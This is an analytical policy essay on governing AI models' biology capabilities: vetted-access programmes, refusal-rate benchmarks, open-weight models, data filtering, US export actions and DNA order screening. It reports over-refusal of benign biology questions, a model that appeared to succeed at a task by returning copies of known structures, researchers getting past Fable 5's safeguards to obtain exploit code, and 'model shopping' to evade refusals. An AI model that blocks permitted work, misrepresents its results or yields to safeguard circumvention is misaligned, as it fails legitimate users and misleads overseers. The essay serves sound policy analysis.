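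Anthropic concluded from these cases that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities. The cases support its claim that a classifier cannot identify intent in highly technical work, but they are much weaker evidence that vetting can. Comparing requests with a declared purpose might have exposed a mismatch, though a real weapons researcher would take care to declare a purpose that matched the requests.

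### Insiders and state institutes

The best-known case of suspected misuse by an insider is the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had worked there for two decades, had helped to develop anthrax vaccines and had assisted the FBI with its early analysis of the letters.

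The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army anthrax researcher, mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A committee of the US National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a valid ID, a respected employer and a legitimate reason to work with anthrax, so he would have passed every check that OpenAI describes for its customers.

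A panel that later reviewed his psychiatric records concluded that they should have disqualified him from a security clearance. An AI company will never see such records, and most people would not want it to. This is a good reason for AI companies to require, as OpenAI does, that customers control insider risk themselves. However, the Army had far stricter controls than a biotech start-up and still missed the warning signs.

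State programmes pose a different problem, because the applicant may be honest. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons work through Biopreparat, a network of outwardly civilian institutes with thousands of researchers. Anthropic points out that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director before he defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle. A scientist in such an institute could certify false statements in an application while sincerely believing them, and no interview or background check on that scientist would reveal the error.

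A front company creates much the same difficulty, because a real business with real employees may serve an owner not named in its application. When an account is compromised, the approved scientist is honest but someone else is using her permissions.

### Why expertise makes the problem worse

A doctorate in virology shows that someone can do virology, but it is weak evidence about their intentions, because a harmless scientist and a dangerous one will have taken the same courses and published in the same journals. It may even be slight evidence that the person is dangerous, since someone who could carry out a biological attack is much more likely to have this training than a random member of the public.

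Access programmes select for ability as well as good intentions, which have opposite effects on risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a vetted scientist is a tenth as likely to be malicious as an untrained member of the public, but that an unrestricted model adds 100 times as much to a trained virologist's chance of success as to an untrained person's. The model would then add ten times as much risk per user among the vetted scientists. The real numbers are unknown, and the result would reverse if vetting were very good or if the model helped experts little.

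A language model may give qualified scientists only modest help in their own speciality. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters to a man who had spent years growing spores, and he would have learned little from a language model. But a weapon requires several kinds of expertise, and the biologists who assessed Mythos 5.1 found that it filled gaps in knowledge of neighbouring fields. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had plenty of money and a biologist with graduate training, but its earlier attempts to use biological weapons failed.

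An attacker who lacks some of the necessary expertise and has no model to help must recruit people, any of whom might refuse, make a mistake or call the police. A model that can replace a colleague supplies the missing expertise without adding a witness. This matters most for a lone insider, who already has the training, access to a laboratory and a plausible reason to be there at night.

These risks are a reason to give each expert only the help that their declared project needs. A gene therapy scientist who wants to redesign a viral shell, for example, does not need help with influenza transmission. Denying experts access altogether would make the programme useless, because they are the people who develop vaccines and medicines.

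### Accidents without bad intent

A qualified scientist can also cause an outbreak by mistake. The influenza project is worrying whatever the researcher intended, because a virus that had adapted to mammals would be just as dangerous if it escaped from the laboratory by accident.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that policy on AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate misuse and paid too little attention to biosafety, the prevention of accidents and other unintended harm. GovAI expects AI to lead to more biological work, and more ambitious work. It is particularly concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and new entrants without biosafety capacity. These actors mean no harm or have ambiguous intent, but may handle dangerous material outside the usual safety procedures.

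Established companies have accidents too. In 2019 a factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant while making a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock. The bacteria escaped in the factory's exhaust air, and more than 10,000 people in the area tested positive. A know-your-customer check would have shown that the manufacturer was licensed and had a legitimate purpose. Accidents also happen in secret programmes. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

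AI could make accidents more likely in two ways. A small company that has always worked with harmless viruses might take on a more dangerous one because the model makes the experiment look manageable. The model could also be wrong, and an order-of-magnitude error of the kind experts found in Mythos 5.1's answers could affect how long someone disinfects a piece of equipment. But a scientist can also ask a model to check a safety plan, and a good answer might prevent an accident. Developers should be careful that their filters do not block such questions.

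The current checks cover accidents unevenly. OpenAI considers biosafety in its special access programme, but its Trusted Access terms require no promises about containment or laboratory training. Monitoring doesn't fill this gap, because OpenAI has no reason to intervene when a well-meaning scientist's requests match the approved project.

GovAI recommends that developers require biosafety certification or similar assurances before giving customers access to models with sufficiently high-risk biology capabilities. This would be easy for a large drug company. For a start-up that works in a rented laboratory, the landlord's certification might have to count, and a company that only designs proteins on computers has no laboratory to certify. A developer could ask such a company which contract laboratory will make and test its designs, and accept that laboratory's certificate. Developers could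 sensibly scale the requirement to the organisms involved, since a full inspection for someone who works with a harmless virus would cause delay and add very little safety.

GovAI also proposes a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses, physical containment standards for automated laboratories, and more attention to biosafety from insurers, grant-makers and investors. The registry would be especially useful because nobody knows how often a model's bad advice leads to an accident. But fear of losing access could discourage honest reports, as it could with OpenAI's 24-hour rule.

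Better biosafety would also help a little against deliberate misuse. Controls on who can enter a laboratory and records of what is in its freezers prevent mistakes and make it harder for an employee to steal material. Safety inspections can also reveal unauthorised work.

### What changes when users are few, named and logged

Supporters of access programmes can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that a programme does not need to identify a bad scientist in advance if it can make misuse risky for that scientist and easier to investigate.

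Limiting access to vetted scientists can lower the total risk because there are so few of them. In the earlier example, each vetted scientist was ten times as risky as a member of the public with the same model. If a developer approved 10,000 scientists instead of opening the model to 100 million people, the total risk would be a thousand times lower. A group of that size is also small enough for staff to review unusual activity and phone a scientist when they have a question.

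Tying access to a real name also helps. When Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts, the operator got new ones within days because they cost almost nothing. An approved virologist cannot easily replace her career or reputation. If she loses her access for misuse, she will find it hard to return under another name, and her employer will want to know what happened.

The anthrax investigation shows why records matter. Genetic analysis led the FBI to a flask of spores that Ivins looked after, and investigators then examined the more than 100 people who could have had access to it. The flask would have been a much less useful clue without a limited list of people. A log of which scientists had asked a model about a particular pathogen could narrow a search in the same way, but innocent people on it would also come under suspicion, as several did in the anthrax case.

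That investigation took almost seven years, far longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic normally keeps conversations. Most biotech companies would not accept having every conversation kept for years. A developer could instead keep a short record of who used the model, for which approved project and whether anything was flagged, without the scientific content. This would reveal much less than a full conversation, and investigators might still learn from it whom to ask.

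Deterrence also depends on the scientist fearing punishment. It should work on someone with a career to protect, less well on someone who expects to die, and hardly at all on a scientist whose government ordered the work and would never prosecute. The developer's most important decision about state institutes is whether to give them access. Koblentz would want to see evidence about a country's weapons programme, among other things, but an AI company is unlikely to have that evidence unless a government shares it.

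## Models and tools that the checks do not cover

A scientist whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can try another company's model, download an open-weight one, or use software made for designing proteins and viruses. One company's check therefore prevents only harm that requires that company's model. If a model without checks gives equally good help, the check delays honest customers while doing little to stop an attacker.

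The thresholds in the companies' safety policies do not measure what one company's refusal achieves, because they compare new models with the much weaker tools of a few years ago. Measuring that requires comparing the refused model with the best help someone could get that day without passing a check.

### Other companies and weaker models

Companies differ greatly in what they refuse. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, ten times each. Experts with PhDs wrote the prompts. Of these, 398 were hazardous and 144 were benign, though some of the benign ones were close to risky subjects. The table combines some of their results with later ones from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

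| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (November 2026) | about 99% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 76% |
| Grok 4.7, from xAI (November 2026) | about 80% | 97 to 99% |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 67% | 98 to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI | 47% | 98 to 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, an older Chinese open-weight model | 6% | 98 to 100% |

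No open-weight model refused more of the hazardous prompts than gpt-oss-120b. Marshall and colleagues warn of "model shopping", in which someone takes a refused question to a more permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, so someone who turned to it would rarely need to try another model.

However, a refusal rate does not measure the quality of a model's answers, and an old model may answer a hard question badly. The results for newer closed models are therefore more troubling. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Google, OpenAI and xAI models together answered about 60% of the hazardous prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered no others.

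A user can also look for a more permissive model from the same company. Anthropic's strongest models refused more than 90% of the hazardous prompts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28%. The avian influenza researcher in Anthropic's September report used Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic concentrates its safeguards on the models that could help most with hazardous work, which is sensible as long as the weaker ones are too weak to give meaningful help.

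Safeguards also change after a model goes on sale. GPT-5.5 refused 67% of the hazardous prompts in May and 52% in July, while the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46% to 74%. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37% of the benign prompts on October 29 and 57% a week later, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts barely changed. A biotech company that gave up on a model in the autumn may find it worth trying again.

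Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a common standard. Models would refuse nearly everyone's questions on a narrow set of catastrophic topics, answer dual-use research questions for verified scientists with institutional oversight, and answer everything else for anyone. This is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic are attempting, and if every seller did it, customers could not get around a refusal by trying another closed model. But no seller can enforce a standard on a model that people run on their own computers.

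### How far behind open-weight models are

By most measures, the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each leading open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its general score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

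How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. However, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the Chinese model scored slightly above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index when it launched in October. All these figures measure general ability, and they exclude models that companies keep for internal use.

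There are fewer comparisons in biology. In August 2025 OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology, as an attacker might. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold. This result was reassuring at the time, but open-weight models have improved greatly since.

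*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison from SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether AI agents could rebuild published biology software. One task was ProteinMPNN, a widely used program that proposes an amino acid sequence for a protein of a given shape. When the agents had the full paper, the best attempt by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached 98% of the original program's score. The best attempts by the two leading closed models in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, reached 94% and 113%. Kimi K3 was therefore about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol on this task. With three attempts per model, their scores are too close to show which is better.

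For a legitimate scientist, an alternative model can already be more useful than a restricted one. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) compared several models' responses to one question about a laboratory method for removing human cells from patient samples so that sequencing can find an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist scored the answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85% each and the answer from Claude Opus 5 at 75%. One question and one grader are not enough to rank the models, and Kimi K3 also scored only 75% on a lower setting. But in this case, a user whom Opus 5.5 refused could get a good answer from DeepSeek for five cents.

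A start-up worried about secrecy can run an open-weight model on its own computers. No seller then keeps its sequences for 30 days, and nobody can change the filter or withdraw the model in the middle of a study. The largest models need expensive hardware, though. A company can instead rent access from a hosting service, as the bede.im researcher did, but its questions then pass through someone else's computers.

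### What a few months are worth

Restricting a closed model delays the day when an attacker can get the same help without any check, but the delay can be short. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. Less than six months later, on December 1, 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which matched Fable 5 in general ability by Raschka's measure. Ergo may well be weaker in biology, but if it is not, Amazon cannot undo the release. Carter and Butchello point out that once developers openly share every component of a model, some version of it will probably always be available.

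By the time an open-weight model catches up with last summer's closed one, the closed developers have released something better, so vetted scientists can stay a few months ahead of everyone else indefinitely. But the help available to everyone else keeps increasing, and at some point it may be enough for an attack, even if vetted scientists have access to better help.

The benefit of the delay to society depends on how defenders use it. Three months could be enough for DNA suppliers to test their order screening against a new model's designs and fix what fails, but it is far too short to develop a vaccine or build a factory. The British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that could use the time, backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will use AI to strengthen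 the country's resilience to biological threats.

Slow vetting shortens the head start that access restrictions give defenders. Anthropic's open call for Mythos applications came only about three weeks before Ergo's release. Until that call, the filter held back most vaccine developers along with attackers. An AI developer that justifies its restrictions by this head start should get defenders through the checks within weeks, since a longer delay would use it up.

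### Managed access to biological design tools

Biological design tools are harder to control than chatbots. They are much smaller than general models, so they are cheap to train and easy to copy and modify. Their developers, many of them academics, also typically publish the weights.

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biosecurity. To choose the right checks, a developer of these tools has to decide how risky its tool is, and the framework gives an example for each level of risk.

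| Risk of the tool | Example |
|---|---|
| Very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules |
| Low | A general model trained on very diverse proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation |
| Medium | A model that designs adeno-associated viruses able to avoid existing immunity |
| High | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how variants behave |

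A tool's level can rise because of new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, or usefulness across many organisms. The medium example is very close to what the gene therapy start-up in Massachusetts wants to do. Under NTI's framework, the start-up's scientists could use such a tool through an API after a check of their contact details and affiliation.

The framework treats a model's code, training data and weights separately. Publishing the code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. With both the code and the data, a competent person with enough computing power can train an equivalent model, and the weights are the finished model. A developer can therefore meet some of the demands of open science without releasing all three.

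Carter and Butchello also argue that hosting a tool can make access fairer. A laboratory without powerful computers or a programmer can do little with a downloadable model but can use one through an API. But scientists have to trust the host. Foreign researchers might avoid a platform run by the US government, and one expert interviewed for the framework said some scientists might not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

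Most of the work falls to funders, developers and hosts. Funders should provide cheap or free computing for developers who manage access, pay for new platforms where none exist, and support standard licences and risk assessments. Developers should consider the risks while building a tool and choose controls to match. Hosts should apply clear and consistent criteria to users, watch for misuse, and keep the tools easy to find, compare and maintain. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to such a platform.

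Academic developers have little career incentive to release their tools under managed access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who serves on promotion committees at the University of Virginia, points out that these committees have only recently begun to reward open software. Most would not give similar credit for a tool released under managed access, and its developer would have to keep paying to host it. Funders could change this by requiring managed access for the riskiest tools they fund and including hosting costs in the grants.

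Even a tool that nobody can download may not stay exclusive. In an experiment by Muthupandiyan and colleagues, AI agents had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet connection. They rebuilt a closed molecular design tool well enough to match its score, even when they had only the abstract of the paper describing it. Each attempt cost about $13 on average. The score measured only whether the molecules were valid, which was an easy test to pass.

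The agents failed to reproduce RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to succeed but had returned copies of known structures. Claude Opus 5 reached at most 60% of the original's score, and its proteins had a suspiciously narrow range of shapes. Kimi K3 scored zero. Withholding code therefore still protects the most complex tools, at least against someone with a small budget. The researchers also wanted to test Fable 5, but it refused the task.

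### Restricting pathogen data

The researchers in that experiment gave the agents a great advantage by supplying the training data. Even a perfect description of a tool is of limited use without suitable data. A proposal by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026, therefore focuses on the data.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes a proposal for five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, modelled on the biosafety levels that determine how laboratories must contain dangerous organisms. Each level would add access controls to those below it. The controls would apply to a narrow class of new virology data, especially results that link a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads, how severe a disease it causes or how well it escapes the immune system. Nearly all other biological data would remain open.

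Scientists already study sensitive patient data under similar rules, for example through the American *All of Us* programme and the British OpenSAFELY platform. But during an outbreak, laboratories around the world need to share pathogen data within days. A control that delayed a vaccine by a month could cause more deaths than it prevented, so the scheme would need a fast emergency procedure agreed in advance.

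The proposal also comes too late to restrict anything already public. It would mainly keep future tools from gaining capabilities that current ones lack. The burden on most biotech companies would be small, but a company that develops vaccines against dangerous viruses would have to submit another application, for access to data.

Like the *Science* group, an international team led by University Medical Center Mainz recommends tiered access to sensitive pathogen data. In a November proposal described in *AI in Medicine and Biology* (2026), a report from the German science news service idw, the team also calls for identity checks and better tracking of critical synthesis equipment, and warns against blanket restrictions.

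### Leaving viruses out of the training data

A developer who wants to publish a model can leave the most sensitive data out of its training. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests data filtering by training protein models of several sizes with and without viral data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. When the filtered models were made larger, their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by only 36% of the normal amount, compared with 99% for other proteins.

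Filtering was also cheap to undo. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the filtered models' lost performance, for at most about $80 in computing for the largest model. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). At that price, filtering is a weak justification for publishing any model whose missing data are easy to find.

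Filtering and data controls would work better together. The $80 figure applies only if the person already has the relevant sequences, as they would for most known viral proteins. If the missing data were unpublished experiments held at a high Biosecurity Data Level, getting the data would be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing.

Filtering harms some areas of medicine more than others. Most of the loss in the largest filtered model involved retroviruses, the family that includes the lentiviruses used to make vectors for some gene therapies. A company working on such a therapy would get a noticeably worse tool, though it could repair the tool as cheaply as anyone else. Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique that might suit such companies better. During training, the developer confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model, which it can then remove.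 The developer could publish the reduced version and give the complete one to vetted users.

### Whether restrictions become pointless when open models catch up

These findings give critics of access controls a good argument. If a free model answers a question as well as Claude does, Anthropic's refusal mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules, and may make misuse harder to notice. Anthropic found the five cases in its September report because the scientists were using its service. It would have seen nothing if they had run Kimi on their own computers.

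An open-weight model may help an attacker less than a closed model with the same scores. The closed model comes with working software, long sessions and technical support, while an attacker with a downloaded model has to set up much of this alone. This difference is smaller than it was when open-weight models were difficult to run, because hosting services now offer them to anyone with a credit card and AI agents can do much of the remaining technical work.

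A weapon also still has to be made in a laboratory. In the 2025 trial, novices with AI did no better at the main task than those without it, even with the classifiers off. But the models in that trial often gave wrong advice, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that newer models were more accurate. The models' inaccuracy was therefore part of the barrier, and open-weight models are improving too.

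Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They work for SecureBio, which has long warned about these risks, but their distinction between manual technique and troubleshooting is useful. Physical work will continue to stop many attackers, mostly when something goes wrong unexpectedly. A better model would also help most in those cases, so a model's lead of a few months in troubleshooting may matter more than the same lead in general knowledge.

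Restrictions on closed models are therefore still worthwhile for the most dangerous topics and for expert help that no open-weight model can match. They are much harder to defend for ordinary virology that a free model explains equally well. Developers could test the leading open-weight models on each restricted topic every few months and relax the filter where those models already provide the same information. However, each company might use the most permissive competitor as an excuse to relax its own filters, so the narrow block on catastrophic topics should stay regardless of what others do.

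As open-weight models improve, more of the protection will have to come from controls on physical materials, such as screening DNA orders, which work the same way whichever model the buyer used.

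## What governments require

OpenAI and Anthropic designed most of their customer checks themselves. None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to ask a biologist for identification, a research purpose or proof of an employer. American companies do have to obey sanctions law, which forbids them from serving people and organisations on official lists.

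### Safety laws and the bills before Congress

Three US states have passed laws on the largest AI developers, and the EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Customer vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
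| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | One of several suggested measures |

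The California law gives a company's voluntary promises some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Anthropic's policy lists exemptions for trusted users among its safeguards. If Anthropic approved customers carelessly, California could argue that it had broken its framework. But a developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

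California's duty to report incidents mostly covers events that have already hurt people, so a developer would probably not have to report a scientist who lied to get approved and was caught before causing harm. The Illinois audits may be more useful, since an auditor could check whether a developer's vetting programme matches its description.

The EU code mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one example of how a developer might release a risky model in stages. The developer can choose other measures instead.

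In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI, which the newsletter Transformer compared that month. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Their main provisions concern which models a company may release rather than who may use them, but they could still make vetting users compulsory in practice. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and officials could make approval conditional on limiting the model's full biology capabilities to vetted scientists.

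Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. It would not obviously cover cases where a customer deliberately misuses a correct answer. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already intervened more forcefully than these laws suggest. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to their strongest models before release. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models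 that Anthropic had released that week.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and, by Spencer Fane's account, had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

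Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an incident unrelated to biology. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. This is the company's own account, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

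On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted American organisations. There were more than 100 of them, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Biotech companies lost less from the suspension than they would today. In June, Fable 5 still blocked nearly all biology and only a small group of cybersecurity partners had Mythos 5, so most biologists mainly lost help with programming, data analysis and writing. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but software that called Fable 5 through the API stopped working until somebody switched it to another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the switch might itself need a review.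 A company that had validated an analysis with one model, or promised a client to use it, could not simply replace it with another.

Spencer Fane pointed out that an eighteen-day suspension falls between the brief outages for which a seller typically gives credits and the long ones that might let a customer terminate the contract. The firm advises customers to agree in advance on what happens when a government forces a suspension, including how soon the seller must tell them, when fees stop and who pays for moving to another model.

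Stricter customer vetting would not have kept the models available to most companies. Vetting mainly establishes that an organisation is legitimate, but the order depended on each user's nationality, and a biotech laboratory may employ people from several countries. Tech Policy Press reported that the June 26 permission addressed this by covering the listed organisations' foreign employees.

When the models came back, they were also slightly worse for some legitimate users. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which make up much of bioinformaticians' work.

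### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on Commerce's legal authority to do this. The rule Commerce cited covers military intelligence users from specified countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners in general.

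It is harder to say what Anthropic exported. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5's users send questions and get answers, but never see the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It might reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive, because the rules do not treat providing compiled software as a release either, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

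A future order about biology might have a stronger legal basis. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department can privately require a licence for activity that it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. Harvard Law Review discusses a theory, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a regulated item. US export rules already cover certain dangerous pathogens and the technology for producing them. A detailed answer about growing one of those pathogens fits the theory much better than a list of software bugs does, so vaccine developers with foreign staff have more reason than most customers to keep track of this argument.

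### What it means to vet customers with the government

Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and did not promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

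Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program under these conditions. The licence requirement had ended two months before Mythos 5.1 came out, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on admitting customers beyond the first American organisations. It had a strong reason to ask first, because it had already lost its best product for 18 days and could lose it again without a hearing.

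OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

It makes sense to involve a government because it may have intelligence on front companies and covert weapons programmes. Starting with American organisations is also practical, since US officials can easily check their records and US courts can punish them. But nationality is a crude measure of danger. The suspect in the anthrax letters was an American who worked for the US Army, and a Danish vaccine maker with a long safety record presumably poses less risk than a month-old company in Delaware.

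Anthropic's announcements leave open whether officials choose customers, supply information about them or only advise on the rules. This matters to applicants because a company turned down over its biosafety can improve it, but a company can do nothing about a rejection based on its government's relations with Washington, and may never learn the reason. Some European lawmakers described the June shutdown as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

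### How DNA suppliers check orders and customers

Suppliers of synthetic DNA, which make and ship molecules from sequences that laboratories send them, have faced much the same problem for far longer. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), former FBI agent Edward You recalls helping with the first federal guidance for these suppliers, published in 2010. The guidance was voluntary, and suppliers still follow its approach.

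The DNA supplier checks who the customer is and compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If either check raises a concern, the supplier asks what the DNA is for, and it can contact the FBI if the answer doesn't resolve the concern. The guidance also recommended keeping order records for at least eight years. Biotech companies have therefore long trusted DNA suppliers with unpublished sequences, including some that they are reluctant to let an AI developer keep for 30 days. However, a DNA supplier sees only the finished sequence, not the failed experiments and half-formed ideas that a scientist types into a chat.

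US law still imposes no general duty on suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders or customers. A 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen both, which left privately funded companies free to buy elsewhere. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require screening. Separate laws restrict the most dangerous pathogens and some exports, whether or not a supplier screens. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would require suppliers to screen orders and check that customers have a legitimate need.

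The checks have done badly in tests. Researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus in the name of an organisation that does no laboratory work. They reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The Ebola fragment sent to a coworking office, described earlier, was a similar failure. Sequence screening has been easier to fix. After Microsoft's researchers showed that AI-designed toxins could evade it, suppliers updated their software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

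You's account helps explain the difference. The experts who wrote the guidance were good at identifying dangerous sequences but did much less about customers' intentions. He would now invite people who understand logistics and relationships between customers and vendors. AI developers could use the same advice, since their programmes also rely heavily on what applicants declare.

Even a flawed check on DNA orders is useful when an AI check fails, because someone with good instructions still has to obtain the material. The supplier also sees the sequence and a delivery address. If each check missed one attacker in ten and the two failed independently, one in a hundred would get past both.

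These safeguards often fail for related reasons, though. A job at a legitimate laboratory would satisfy both an AI developer and a DNA supplier, and a scientist who already has a pathogen doesn't need to order anything. RAND, a research organisation, recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, from managing access to sensitive information to disrupting access to materials. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports the view of RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, that the measures should reinforce one another.

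### Whether to make the rules common

When careful customer checks are optional, a DNA supplier that does them pays for the staff, annoys honest buyers and may lose sales to a competitor that doesn't. AI developers have the same incentive to check less carefully. A common standard would remove much of that incentive, and a biotech company could then prepare one set of documents for every seller, perhaps including its DNA supplier.

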